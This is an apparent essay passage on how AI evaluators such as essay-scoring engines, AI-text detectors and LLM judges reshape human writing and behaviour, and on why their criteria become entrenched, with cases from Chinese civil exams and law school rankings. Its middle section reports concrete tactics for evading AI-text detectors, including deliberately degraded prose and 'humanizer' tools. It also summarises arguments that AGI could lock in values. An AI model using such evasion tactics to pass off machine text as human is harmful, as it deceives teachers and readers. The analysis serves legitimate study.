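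Mıhcı measured vocabulary in 18,989 abstracts from 2019 to 2026. Words associated with AI rose from 1.9 to 14.0 per 10,000 words in computational linguistics and from 1.7 to 8.7 in neuroscience, but hardly changed in mathematics. Mıhcı argues that once readers have accepted rewritten text as human, "the disguise becomes part of the answer key". The word counts are consistent with this argument, but they don't show that any developer has put such text into a reference set.

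Times Higher Education's *ChatGPT drives rise of ‘flowery language’ in journal abstracts* reports an estimate that authors used language models on at least 13.5% of abstracts in one year, so an unfiltered collection of recent abstracts is no longer purely human writing. Authors also seem to avoid words once people associate them with ChatGPT. Geng and Trotta's *Human-LLM Coevolution* found that "delve" became much rarer soon after people identified it as a ChatGPT word in early 2024, while less conspicuous words that ChatGPT favours, such as "significant", continued to become more common.

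Developers can avoid AI-influenced text by using older writing. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026), for example, takes its human examples from 34,925 abstracts that the journal PNAS published between 2009 and 2018. But human writing also changes over time. Ren, Raghavan and Garg (2026), in *Hitting a Moving Target*, trained an existing detection method on abstracts from 2010 and applied it to abstracts from 2020, before ChatGPT existed. The method estimated that AI had written 15.1% of the sentences, when the true figure was presumably close to zero.

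A detector trained on old text may misclassify the writing of people whose vocabulary has since changed as AI-generated, while one trained on new text may classify AI writing as human. Even a correct count of AI-associated words can't fully separate AI writing from human writing. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) notes that such counts combine text that a model drafted or edited with text by people whose own vocabulary has shifted.

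### Evidence from outside the loop

Developers can still detect these errors, but they need evidence that the evaluator has not influenced. Such evidence is easier to find in some fields than in others.

The best evidence is often an outcome that matters in its own right, such as the Kenyan participants' incomes or how well students later write at university, provided the university doesn't judge their writing with the same engine or by the same altered standards. For admissions and hiring, the outcome data must also include some people the evaluator would have rejected. An independent outcome is harder to find for a research paper, because conference acceptance may itself bring readers and citations.

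Re-marking old work can show whether human standards have changed, if the original marks were kept too. Teachers could mark a batch of essays from before the engine arrived, without seeing the old marks. If essays with long words now do better than they did originally, the teachers' standards have changed. This wouldn't establish which standard was right, because teachers may have had good reasons to change their minds. The results also become harder to interpret as the essays' topics and style become dated.

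People the evaluator has not affected can serve as a comparison group. Mertens and colleagues suggest studying coma patients in countries where doctors seldom withdraw life support, although differences in quality of care complicate the comparison. In Merton's strikebreaking case, the comparison group was the unions that had admitted Black workers. Such groups exist only as long as some places don't use the evaluator, and even there, students may learn its criteria from textbooks or online advice.

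Where no such population exists, researchers can sometimes create one. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend trials that randomly give some caregivers access to a model and compare outcomes for all the patients. In the radiotherapy example, such a trial would show that more patients died where doctors used the model, even though its AUC had improved.

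## How adapted behaviour becomes habit, teaching and training data

Comparing people who face an evaluator with people who don't works only if adaptation stays within the first group and stops when the evaluation stops. But people can keep up an adapted behaviour out of habit, pass it on as advice, or leave it in the texts and records that developers use to build later models. Some evidence supports each of these routes, though little of it comes from people whom an AI was judging.

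### Habits left over from training an AI

In *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023) tested whether people act differently when they know an AI will learn from them. They used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. Someone who cared only about money would accept any offer, but many people turn down a small share because it seems unfair.

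In the first experiment, 213 people responded to 24 offers of between $1 and $6 out of $10. The researchers told 110 of them that their choices would train an AI they would meet in a later session, and showed them a picture of a webcam as a reminder. The other 103 heard nothing about training. People who thought they were training an AI rejected more of the unfair offers ($3 or less). The gap was about 0.36 standard deviations, calculated from the published test statistics. In a second experiment, the gap was 0.6 to 0.7 standard deviations, and it was about as large when only other people would meet the AI. TRIADS, the Washington University institute that funded the work, describes much the same result in a further version where nobody would meet the AI.

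Participants received 5% of what they earned in one randomly chosen round, so rejecting a $3 offer cost them at most 15 cents. Treiman and colleagues acknowledge that people might be less principled with more money at stake.

The evidence on habit comes from five experiments in a later paper, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*. Each had roughly 200 to 300 participants, according to WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*. People who had played once could return to play again, and this time the researchers told them that no AI would learn from their choices. Those who had trained an AI the first time still behaved differently, so the change had outlasted the instruction that caused it. It is unclear how long the change would last. In the 2023 experiments the follow-up was due within a few weeks, which is short compared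 with the years a student may spend writing for a scoring engine.

Treiman and colleagues call the new behaviour habitual, but people may instead remember how they played before and want to be consistent, or they may have learned in the first session to see the game as a question of fairness. Kool also doubts that participants were thinking hard about the AI's future, and told WashU that they "could just be taking the easy way out."

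The follow-up *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025) supports that doubt. Some participants trained an AI that would later respond to their own proposals. Accepting unfair offers would have earned them money immediately and again later, when the AI had learned to accept low offers from them. They rejected unfair offers anyway, which suggests that they were following intuition instead of calculating. If so, people may not notice when the reason for an adapted behaviour has gone.

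These participants changed their behaviour to teach an AI that wasn't scoring them, and they returned to the same game. The experiments make it plausible that students would keep writing for a scoring engine after their last machine-scored test, but they don't show that such habits carry over to other kinds of writing. If they do, a developer who switches off an evaluator for a month to record people's natural behaviour may instead record habits they formed under it.

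### Students who write to get past AI detectors

Advice on satisfying an evaluator can reach people who have never faced it, as coaches' templates for English tests do. Advice about AI-text detectors is unusual in that it steers writers away from a style, rather than towards the features a scoring engine rewards.

Many Chinese universities now limit how much of a graduation thesis a detector may flag as AI-generated. The limit is usually 20% in the humanities and social sciences and 15% in science, engineering and medicine, according to Huxiu's June 2026 feature *为降论文AI率，毕业生开始故意写病句* (roughly, "To lower their theses' AI score, graduates start writing faulty sentences on purpose").

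One student in the feature scored 36.5%. The detector had marked the abstracts, the questionnaire and half the conclusions as AI writing, although the student had typed them all by hand. Another student scored 56%, partly because the detector flagged the words of the student's interviewees. The detector also tended to flag passages that began with "first", "second" and "third".

Students exchange tips on social media for avoiding AI detection, such as adding conversational particles and using fewer dashes and quotation marks. One student followed such tips and then had to rewrite the thesis because the supervisor found it too colloquial. Another student, helping a friend with a 60,000-character thesis, carefully revised one section to match official terminology, but the detector still flagged it as AI-written. The student then had an AI turn the section into clumsy, disjointed prose and repaired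 only the worst of it. The student also had to drop precise terms, and shuffled paragraphs, put a conclusion before its reasons and inserted an irrelevant sentence. The thesis's AI-detection score fell from 27.5% to 3.4%.

This is gaming, and here it made the work worse. It also involved a lot of guesswork. One student cut stock phrases from a classmate's thesis and added chatty filler, but the score rose from 99% to 99.6%. A score of 0% also made students nervous, so they would put a few AI-sounding phrases back in.

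A Huxiu feature shows that some students make their own writing worse so that it doesn't look AI-generated, and that advice on how to do this circulates. No known survey has measured how many students do it. The feature cites a 2024 survey of more than 3,000 Chinese students and university staff, but only for figures on AI use, with 64% using AI frequently and nearly three in ten students using it for papers or homework.

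Part of the advice has some basis. For *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) ran 642 published abstracts, and AI rewrites of them, through two commercial detectors. Among the recent abstracts and their rewrites, detector scores tended to be higher for texts with more long words and more words from a standard academic list, with correlations of 0.30 to 0.35. Essay-scoring engines such as e-rater give credit for long words, so a student whose essay goes through both kinds of software may have reasons both to use long words and to avoid them.

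But the correlation pools human and AI text, so it doesn't prove that long words make detectors flag text people wrote themselves. Neither detector flagged any of the 306 original abstracts from 2013 to 2015, which were presumably full of academic vocabulary. The Chinese students' work went through different detectors, and nobody has verified what the students reported. Fear of a false accusation could change how people write even where false accusations are rare.

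Writers who use AI only to polish their own text run a much clearer risk. Karr and colleagues had a language model improve the prose of each abstract, and one detector flagged 64% to 80% of the results, depending on the period, while the other flagged 38% to 49%. After they put all the texts through a "humanizer", a program sold for evading detection, fewer than 4% of the AI rewrites were still flagged. A student who has an AI polish a draft they wrote themselves may therefore be more likely to face an accusation than one who has an AI write everything and pays for a humanizer.

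The humanizer's changes resembled the students' remedies. The share of long words fell from 18.4% to 13.8%, academic words became less common, and the texts became about a quarter longer, with a less varied vocabulary. If enough people use such programs or imitate their effects, plainer and wordier prose could become the safe way to write.

Some writers have more reason than others to adapt to AI detectors. *Group-Differentiated Discourse on Generative AI in High School Education* (2026) cites a finding that detectors flagged more than 60% of English test essays by non-native speakers, but less than 10% of those by native speakers. One explanation is that people with a smaller vocabulary choose more predictable words, which some detectors treat as a sign of AI. Adapting wouldn't protect everyone equally, because detectors disagree. *Style as a Confound* (2026) found that detectors had widely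 different false-positive rates on the same human texts, and that the same edit could lower one detector's score and raise another's.

### When adapted text trains the next model

People publish much of what they write for evaluators, including research papers, product pages and sample essays. Developers of language models collect public text in bulk, so later models learn from this writing as they do from any other text. Features that earned high scores become more common in the training data, and the new model is more likely to produce them. If LLM judges favour familiar text, which researchers still dispute, a judge built on that model may also reward these features more. The ratings that developers use in training can also reinforce these features, because earlier models may already have shaped what the raters prefer.

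The amount of affected text could be large. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues, 2026) summarises a study which estimated that up to 22% of computer science papers showed signs of AI modification by late 2024. That figure doesn't distinguish papers adapted to please a reviewer from papers edited only to improve their English. No known study has traced a feature from an evaluator's criteria, through people's writing, to a later model's judgments.

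The closest research is about chatbot users. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that models learn people's beliefs, strengthen those beliefs by repeating them with apparent authority, and then learn the strengthened beliefs. They call it "lock-in" when one set of beliefs becomes dominant and persistent while the alternatives dwindle.

Their mathematical model has a chatbot and, say, 100 users who all want to estimate an unknown quantity. In each round, every user takes a new measurement, with random error, and combines it with the chatbot's latest estimate. The chatbot then combines all the users' estimates. The chatbot discounts each user's stated confidence by multiplying it by λ₁ (lambda), and users discount the chatbot's by multiplying it by λ₂. But users treat the chatbot as an independent source, although its estimate already contains their earlier ones,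 so they count the same measurements twice, and the chatbot learns from the resulting estimates.

Suppose each of 100 users sends the chatbot one unit of confidence. The chatbot receives 100 × λ₁ units, and each user gets 100 × λ₁ × λ₂ back. If both discounts are 0.1, each user gets one unit back. If they are higher, more confidence comes back than went out, so confidence grows exponentially, while each new measurement adds only a fixed amount. The random errors of the first few rounds then outweigh all later measurements, and the group becomes certain of a wrong answer. Qiu and colleagues prove that this happens whenever the number of users times λ₁ times λ₂ is above 1. At 1 or below, the estimates eventually reach the truth.

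The threshold of 0.1 falls as the number of users rises, but the model leaves out factors that could make it harder to pass than it sounds. People may give less weight to each opinion in a larger group, and they can check facts elsewhere. The chatbot can also have sources of knowledge other than its users.

The same mathematics could describe a scoring engine and the teachers whose marks it learns from, if each treated the other's scores as independent confirmation. Qiu and colleagues don't apply it this way, but they do suggest that science could drift towards whatever language models favour if authors and reviewers both rely on these models.

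The researchers also simulated the process in ordinary language. A small OpenAI model played 100 people with opinions on one of four contested questions from a Reddit debating forum, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. Another copy played a trusted authority, which read everybody's opinions and issued a summary that the others consulted. On all four questions, the group ended up near one extreme, around 0.1 or 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. This shows how convergence could happen, but the design favours it because the same model played every part, and the researchers told the simulated people how far to trust the authority and gave them no new evidence.

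The real-world test used WildChat, a year of conversations between 167,062 people and versions of ChatGPT on a free site. The researchers extracted about 5.4 million concepts from the conversations and arranged them in a tree, with related concepts on the same branch. Messages count as diverse if two concepts picked from them at random usually sit on distant branches. The main analysis covered the 2.5% of concepts most concerned with morality, politics or religion.

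If retraining on human data narrows what people talk about, diversity should start to fall faster when a new model version replaces an old one. Gradual changes, such as a shift in who uses the site, would be unlikely to bend the trend suddenly on that date. On the main measure, the trend bent downwards at all three version changes that Qiu and colleagues could test.

The results over the whole year were less consistent. The diversity of moral, political and religious concepts fell in messages to GPT-4 but rose in messages to GPT-3.5-turbo. Qiu and colleagues suggest that users may have learned to exploit a versatile model's abilities, which would work against lock-in. When they followed the most active 1% of users individually, version changes were associated with lower diversity on all six measures, but only two of the results were statistically significant. The main measure narrowly missed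 significance (p = 0.07).

Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence and say they are not certain why the drops occurred. A new version differs from the old one in many ways besides being trained on newer human data. For instance, it may steer conversations differently, and people's next messages depend partly on what it just wrote. A real fall in diversity after an update wouldn't establish that the training loop caused it.

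### Telling evaluation apart from imitation

AI can change how people talk without judging them. *Role Reversals*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development analysed 740,000 hours of YouTube talks and other recordings and found that speakers had begun to use more of the words that ChatGPT overuses, such as "delve" and "meticulous". Kosch and colleagues note that the researchers linked the rise to ChatGPT's release with a synthetic control, a method that combines unaffected cases to estimate what would have happened without the release. Podcast guests are not scored on whether they use these words, and one of the researchers, Levin Brinkmann, attributes the change to unconscious imitation.

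People can also absorb opinions from a tool while using it. In an experiment that Kosch and colleagues describe, 1,506 people wrote with an AI assistant that leaned towards one side of a debate. The assistant shifted both what they wrote and the opinions they reported afterwards.

The WildChat results belong with these studies because no evaluator was scoring the users. The ultimatum games come closer to evaluation, since people changed their choices in response to how an AI would use those choices. Only the detector cases involve people reshaping their work for a score, and the evidence for this is a handful of personal accounts.

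Detectors are still a promising place to look, because imitation and evaluation should have opposite effects on word choice. Someone who reads a lot of AI text will tend to pick up its vocabulary, while someone who fears a detector will try to avoid those words. The sharp fall in "delve" after people identified it as a ChatGPT word looks like avoidance. Kosch and colleagues analysed all 14,262 papers since 1982 from CHI, the largest conference on human-computer interaction, and found that words associated with AI likewise peaked around 2024 and then became less common. But newer models may simply use those words less, and writers who did avoid them may have worried more about readers' scorn than about detectors.

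The CHI papers also show how easily a long trend can be mistaken for an effect of AI. Their prose became denser, but the shift towards longer words began before researchers could have used language models. Their vocabulary also became more varied. Papers began to share more phrasing in 2021, before ChatGPT, but the amount they shared had returned to its historical level by 2026. A study that compared only 2020 with 2024 might have reported a lasting convergence caused by AI.

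To show that evaluation had changed a culture, researchers would have to hold exposure to AI constant and vary only the evaluation. A university could give all its students the same AI tools but run a detector on the essays of some randomly chosen seminar groups. Months later, the researchers would ask all the students for a piece of writing that no detector would see. If students from the checked groups still avoided long words and orderly transitions, the detector would have created a habit. The researchers could then give some new students writing advice from the checked groups and others advice from the unchecked groups. If the newcomers' prose differed in the same way, even though no detector had scored them, the detector's criteria would have become part of what students teach each other.

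## Why criteria become costly to change

Students at a university that uses an AI detector learn which phrases to avoid and teach this to younger students. If the university switches the detector off, that knowledge becomes useless, because it won't help with a human marker. Losses like this can keep a criterion in use even when everybody knows of a better one, so good evidence of an evaluator's mistakes is not always enough to change the evaluator.

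### Who loses when a criterion changes

When a teacher has spent ten years building lessons around an essay-scoring engine, a new criterion destroys the value those lessons would have had in future years. Economists would call the time already spent a sunk cost and say that it shouldn't influence the decision to change the criterion. Students lose less, because each year's newcomers haven't invested anything yet. Commercial coaches may even gain, since a change gives them something new to sell, as when Pearson extended human checks on its English test in 2025.

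Scores also have to stay comparable over time. A university comparing applicants who took a test in different years needs a score of 600 to mean the same thing for all of them. In 1995 the College Board shifted the scale of the SAT, an American university admissions test, and had to give universities tables for converting old scores. Changing the criteria is harder than changing the scale, because no table can convert a vocabulary score into a reasoning score.

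Developers who want continuity may test a new essay-scoring engine against the old one's scores, which turns the old criteria into the standard. Suppose the old engine gives 20% of essays the wrong mark. A perfect replacement would agree with it on 80% of essays, while one that reproduced every mark, including the mistakes, would agree on 100%.

Other institutions base rules on a test's scores. Universities and three governments use Pearson's test, and each has to decide which score to require. If the test starts rewarding different abilities, they all have to decide again. This is usually a reason to leave the test unchanged, but a large user can also force a change. In 2001 the president of the University of California, one of the SAT's biggest users, proposed dropping the SAT, and the College Board responded with a revision that included a compulsory essay.

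People selected by a criterion often end up applying it to others. Students who write the way examiners like become teachers and examiners themselves. They can defend the criterion sincerely, because they are good at what it measures and so are likely to think it matters.

### Why nobody wants to move first

In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), the economist W. Brian Arthur modelled two technologies that both become more useful as more people adopt them. A few chance choices early on can give one of them a lead that later adopters have no reason to undo, even if the other would have served everyone better.

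Training for a criterion becomes more valuable as more people do it, because more teachers, textbooks and employers then cater for it. Suppose people can train for an old criterion or a new one, and *s* is the share who train for the old one. Training for the old criterion is worth 4 + 6*s* to each person, and training for the new one is worth 7 + 6(1 − *s*). The new criterion is better in itself, with a value of 7 compared with 4, and the rest of each criterion's value depends on how many people train for it.

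| Share who have switched | Value of old training | Value of new training | Average for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 7 | 10 |
| 10% | 9.4 | 7.6 | 9.2 |
| 25% | 8.5 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| 50% | 7 | 10 | 8.5 |
| 75% | 5.5 | 11.5 | 10 |
| 100% | 4 | 13 | 13 |

When everyone uses the old criterion, a person who switches alone sees their payoff fall from 10 to 7, although everyone would get 13 if they all switched together. Once a quarter of people have switched, each of the others does better by switching too.

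The table also shows that even after the balance has tipped, the average person remains worse off than at the start until three-quarters of people have switched. A reformer who checked the results halfway through would find that the reform had lowered the average from 10 to 8.5.

Having to retrain makes people less willing to switch first. If retraining lowers a person's payoff by 2 points, people with the old training won't want to switch until about 42% of the others have, although everyone would still gain if they all switched together (13 − 2 = 11). Newcomers don't have to retrain, so their tipping point is still 25%.

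Economists disagree about how often markets get stuck like this. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis argued in 1990 that no rival had been proven better than the QWERTY keyboard, the usual example. Getting stuck also depends on people choosing separately. An authority that controls a test can announce a new criterion and a starting date, and everyone has to switch at the same time.

### The eight-legged essay

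The Chinese state had that authority. From the 1480s until 1901, apart from short breaks, it required civil service candidates to write "eight-legged" essays. These explained a passage from the Confucian classics in a fixed series of sections, some made of matching pairs of sentences.

Candidates invested heavily in the classical curriculum. The historian Benjamin Elman, in *清代前中期士人的社会角色* (roughly, "The social role of the literati in the early and middle Qing"), estimates that about three million people had a stake in it by the nineteenth century. One teacher told new pupils in 1789 that they could memorise the Five Classics, more than 200,000 characters, in 690 days. The trade in exam books also grew. Shen (沈, 2012), in *清代坊刻考試用書的影響與朝廷的回應*, a study of commercial exam handbooks, quotes a description of them in the early nineteenth century as like mountains and seas. An anonymous newspaper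 editorial from 1898, translated in Macmillan's *Education and Examination*, complains that students spent any spare time trying to master the essay.

The government dropped the essay once, in the 1660s. *Policies and Institutions of the Oboi Regency 1661–1669* (2011) describes how four Manchu regents ruled for a child emperor. In 1663 the government announced an examination that put policy questions first. Wei Yijie, an official who had pressed for the change, believed that candidates who did well on them would be more useful to the dynasty. The new format applied to the examinations of 1664 and 1667, and the government brought the essay back in 1668.

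According to the *Draft History of Qing*, compiled after the dynasty fell, Huang Ji, a vice-minister of rites, argued for restoring the criterion in 1665. He objected that the shortened examination was too easy, and that people would neglect the teachings of the sages if they no longer had to write about the classics. He did not appeal to the years that candidates had spent practising. Success under the rule did not always lead people to defend it either. Huang had passed the highest examination in 1647, but Wei, who did not defend the rule, had passed it in 1646. The episode shows that a government could drop the criterion and then restore it within five years, but it is weak evidence that wasted training was the reason.

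Later reforms fit that explanation better. In 1792 the minister of rites asked the emperor to stop using a Song dynasty commentary on one of the Five Classics, the *Spring and Autumn Annals*, and the emperor agreed immediately. Elman finds the ease of this change surprising, but few candidates had specialised in the *Annals*, so it caused most people very little trouble. Of 60 successful candidates in Sichuan in 1765, only nine had chosen either the *Annals* or the *Record of Rites*, and three more had studied all five classics.

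The scholar Qian Daxin proposed a change that would have affected every candidate. He wanted the first session of the examination, which largely decided the ranking, to give priority to the Five Classics instead of the Four Books, another set of classics. Qian pointed out that after four centuries there was a model essay for every question examiners could take from the Four Books, so candidates could study the models and skip the books. The government rejected his proposal. The minister of rites was better placed than Qian to get a reform through, so the amount of wasted training may not explain the whole difference in outcome.

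Examiners had their own reason to keep the essay. Elman (2014), in *Late Traditional Chinese Civilization in Motion, 1400–1900*, says its fixed form gave them a "grid" for marking papers quickly. Eventually there were too many candidates for examiners to read each essay carefully, and the final rankings became "very haphazard". The required form was thus more stable than the examiners' judgment of which essays were better.

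The essay lost its place after a series of political crises. After Japan defeated China in 1895, reformers began to treat the examinations as a symbol of backwardness. The emperor abolished the essay in 1898, but the Empress Dowager restored it after seizing power that autumn. Han (韩, 2021) recounts in *科举改制与诏开进士馆的缘起* how new rules in 1901 replaced it with other kinds of essay. The government ended the whole examination system in 1905. Elman argues that the reformers underestimated what they were dismantling. New schools could not readily take over the examinations' role in mobilising millions of educated people, and this problem became visible only after the examinations ended.

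### Law school rankings

Some evaluators have no authority over the people they judge. U.S. News & World Report has ranked American law schools every year since 1990, but no law requires anyone to use the rankings. The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder studied how schools responded to them in *Rankings and Reactivity* (2007) and *Engines of Anxiety* (2016), the second of which draws on more than 200 interviews.

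They found that schools changed their practices to suit the ranking formula. Many moved scholarship money towards applicants with high admission test scores, because the ranking counted the entering class's scores. Some put applicants with lower scores into part-time programmes, whose students' scores for years did not count. Some gave their own graduates temporary jobs to raise the employment rate.

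A school's past rank also influenced its new one by affecting its reputation. A large part of each school's score came from a survey in which academics, lawyers and judges rated the reputation of law schools across the country. Few people know that many schools well, so respondents could rely on what they remembered of earlier rankings.

Most deans disliked the ranking, and at one time most signed a letter urging applicants not to rely on it. But applicants, employers and alumni used it anyway, so a school that ignored it risked losing good students to its rivals. Refusing to cooperate could also hurt a school. Reed College, an undergraduate college in Oregon, was like the person in the table who switches alone. It stopped sending data for the magazine's college ranking in 1995, and its position fell sharply.

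In November 2022 Yale Law School, which had come first every year, announced that it would stop taking part in the U.S. News ranking. It objected that the formula discouraged schools from supporting public-interest careers and giving need-based aid. Harvard withdrew the same day, and more than 40 of the roughly 190 schools eventually joined them. U.S. News consulted over 100 deans and changed the formula for the ranking it published in May 2023. It cut the weight on reputation surveys from 40% to 25% and the weight on admission test scores and undergraduate grades from 20% to 9%. It raised the weight on employment after graduation from 14% to 33%.

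A few months of joint action produced a larger change than thirty years of criticism had. The boycott also complicates the idea that winners defend the criteria that favor them, since Yale, which had always ranked first, led it. Yale probably risked little by doing so, because few applicants needed a magazine's ranking to know that it was a good school.

U.S. News still ranked the boycotting law schools, using data that they had to publish for the American Bar Association, and Yale tied with Stanford for first place. After U.S. News changed the weights, schools had different targets but still had a reason to improve whatever the formula counted.

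### Why gaming does not always force a revision

Goodhart's law suggests that criteria should not become entrenched, because the more people game a measure, the sooner its users should find it useless and replace it. The Kenyan phone experiment supports the claim that gaming makes a measure less useful, since the app's predictions got worse within a week of people seeing its rules.

The SAT's compulsory essay, introduced in 2005 and marked by human readers, is a good example of the whole sequence. That year Les Perelman, who later tested essay-scoring engines with nonsense, looked at sample essays published by the College Board. Longer essays got higher marks, and factual mistakes seemed to make no difference. Coaches could teach students to write at length and bring memorised examples. The New York Times Magazine later reported that David Coleman, before he became president of the College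 Board in 2012, invited Perelman to a meeting about the essay. In 2014 the board announced that the essay would become optional in 2016, and in 2021 it dropped the optional version for most students.

The College Board removed the SAT essay despite its training courses, handbooks and eleven years of scores. It was easier to remove than the eight-legged essay for two reasons. Universities could compare essay scores with students' later grades, and the College Board acknowledged that the essay had added little to the test's ability to predict how students would do. The essay was also a separate part of the test, so the board could remove it and keep the reading and mathematics sections.

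Gaming probably wasn't the only reason. A single short essay is an unreliable measure even if nobody games it, because the same student may do well on one topic and badly on another. Many universities had also never used the essay scores much, so few institutions had rules that depended on them.

Candidates in China were widely known to memorise model essays. The government responded by adding a poetry question in the 1750s and, from 1793, requiring candidates to answer on all Five Classics. These changes made the examination harder but kept the essay.

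The comparison suggests that gaming forces a real revision only if someone who controls the evaluator needs it to measure something. The Chinese government wanted capable officials, but it also needed an orderly way to turn people away, which even a heavily gamed test can provide. Only 2% to 3% of candidates could expect to pass the provincial examination. An employer with a thousand applications for one job has a similar need, and may keep screening software even if its choices are little better than chance.

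### Criteria that people come to value

Few people will publicly defend a trick for raising their scores. Students who do it by repeating paragraphs may want the loophole to stay open, but they can't argue that repetition makes an essay good. But people who have come to admire what they first learned for a score can defend it sincerely, and some of them will become the next teachers and examiners.

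Elman writes that by the eighteenth century even critics of the eight-legged essay, including people who had repeatedly failed the examinations, praised its literary merits. The scholar Zhang Xuecheng doubted its usefulness but still taught writing with it.

Poetry gives a clearer test, because the Ming dynasty dropped it from the main examinations around 1370 and it did not return until 1756. Educated people went on writing and collecting poems during those almost four centuries, so when officials wanted a new way to separate a growing number of candidates, they could use poetry. Elman also connects its return with a scholarly movement to revive older learning and study how ancient Chinese had sounded. People's attachment to poetry was therefore not the only cause, but it preserved a skill that the examinations had stopped rewarding.

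This suggests that valued adaptation can entrench a criterion more deeply than gaming, since it may outlast the reward and even help bring the criterion back. That doesn't make the criterion wrong, because people may value a skill after practising it has shown them something worthwhile. One test is whether they keep practising it when nobody is marking them. Literati kept writing poems when there were no marks for them, whereas few people went on writing eight-legged essays after 1905. But the collapse of the dynasty changed much else about Chinese writing at the same time.

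The test can't distinguish a taste people would have developed anyway from one they acquired from the evaluator. A teacher who has come to love long words will use them outside work too, whether or not the evaluator caused the preference.

### How far an evaluator can move people

Adaptation can entrench a criterion only if the evaluator changes what people do. Moritz Hardt, Meena Jagadeesan and Celestine Mendler-Dünner proposed a measure of this influence in *Performative Power* (2022). A firm's performative power is how much it would change people's behavior, on average, if it took whichever available action had the largest effect.

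Suppose a testing company could change its scoring engine in two ways. The first would make every student's essay 30 words longer. The second would make half the students write 50 words more and half write 50 words fewer. The second change would leave the average length the same, but it would change the length of each student's essay by 50 words, so the company's performative power over essay length is 50.

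Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain that performative power can measure either what a platform could plausibly cause or the effect of something it has done. They also show that a firm with little performative power can't do better than ordinary learning from the data it observes.

Mendler-Dünner, Gabriele Carovano and Hardt later measured this for online search, in *An Engine, Not a Camera* (2024). Volunteers installed a browser extension that sometimes rearranged their search results at random. When it moved Google's top result down by one place, that result lost roughly 40% of its clicks. A search engine can reorder results in the same way, so its power over clicks is at least this large. The experiment measured what searchers did within seconds, so it could not show how website owners would rewrite their pages over the following years.

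This kind of power is different from entrenchment, because a company that can move millions of people towards a criterion may also be able to move them away from it. If the criterion has become entrenched, moving people away from it will be harder than moving them towards it was. Researchers could test for this by making the same change to a scoring rule in schools that have used it for one year and in schools that have used it for ten. If teachers in the ten-year schools changed their lessons less, the old criterion would have become harder to change with use, which the company's power over new users does not show.

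Competition can reduce performative power. *Performative Power* shows that two firms offering perfect substitutes may have none, because people can leave whichever firm demands more of them. But a job applicant can't ask to be evaluated by a different employer's software, and a visa applicant can choose only among the tests the government accepts.

### When many institutions use the same model

Competition also does less to correct bad criteria if the competitors all use evaluators from the same AI company. Suppose three employers each wrongly reject 20% of good applicants. If their mistakes are independent, only 0.8% of good applicants will be rejected by all three (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If they use the same model in the same way, all three will reject the same 20%.

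The employers would then also lose a way to discover the mistake. When someone rejected by one firm succeeds at another, it shows that the rejection was wrong. If every firm rejects them, nobody sees how well they would have worked. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan proved that two firms can make worse hires overall by sharing an algorithm, even if it is more accurate than the separate judgments it replaces.

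A shared model also makes adaptation more worthwhile. Suppose an applicant applies to ten employers, and learning to satisfy one model takes 3 points of effort and improves each application it judges by 1 point. If the employers use ten models with unrelated criteria, none is worth learning. If they all use the same model, the applicant gains 10 points for the same effort. Coaches then have one large market instead of ten small ones, and an employer who switches alone has to judge applicants who have all prepared for the shared model.

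The same arrangement could make a criterion easier to change. The AI company can replace the model, which may change every customer's criteria without any customer deciding to change them. Applicants who had learned what the old model favored would lose the benefit of that effort, much as Chinese candidates did in 1663. Employers who want comparable scores might ask to keep the old version, so the result would depend on how long the company was willing to run it. The new model may also have learned much the same preferences from much the same text.

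The evidence about shared models comes mostly from theory and from studies of whether models make the same mistakes. No known study has compared how hard criteria are to change in industries that share a model and in those that don't.

### The argument for lasting lock-in

Some philosophers and researchers worry about a much more extreme outcome, which William MacAskill calls "value lock-in" in *What We Owe the Future* (2022): an event that makes one set of values persist for an extremely long time. One of his examples is China, where several schools of thought competed until the state began to favour Confucianism under the Han dynasty. Confucianism remained influential for about two thousand years.

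In *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work, could make values last far longer. Human institutions drift because people die and their successors read the founding documents differently. An AI system could keep an exact digital copy of its original values, along with a copy of a mind able to interpret them in new situations. Redundant copies could correct each other's errors. If a dominant institution run by such systems faced no serious rival, it could in principle pursue the same goals for millions of years.

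They argue that this would be technically feasible, but not that anyone will do it. It also requires that developers can give AI systems stable goals and that some group gains enough power to stop everyone else from interfering.

Performative feedback would contribute little to this kind of preservation. Lock-in requires accurate copying, but retraining on people's responses usually changes a criterion. In the earlier college example, retraining raised the weight on preparation by a quarter before the weight settled. An essay-scoring engine that rewards long words also doesn't lock in anyone's moral values. To do that, the feedback would have to affect judgments about what is good or true, as in the study of chatbots that learn from the users they influence, and the evidence for that is still preliminary.

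The loop would also have to survive people with reason to break it. The state backed the Chinese examinations, millions of people had trained for them, and the same system had selected the examiners. The essay still disappeared within six years of a lost war, because reformers could compare their own institutions with those of foreign powers. A similar evaluator that covered the whole world would have no outside rival to expose its failures, but nothing close to that exists now. The law school boycott also shows that people inside a loop can organise against it.

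The feedback could matter more before any lock-in. If a group gains the power to fix its values for a very long time, it will fix the values its members hold at that moment. By then, AI evaluators may have spent years influencing which arguments get published and which applicants get hired, and therefore who belongs to that group and what its members believe.

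## Ways to keep an evaluator's criteria open to revision

An essay-scoring engine or a hiring tool can easily keep bad criteria for a decade, which is far more likely than locking in values for millions of years. Their operators can reduce this risk by intervening at several points in the feedback loop. Nobody has tried any of these remedies on an AI evaluator for long, so the case for each rests on theory, short experiments or the history of older tests.

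### Learning how people respond

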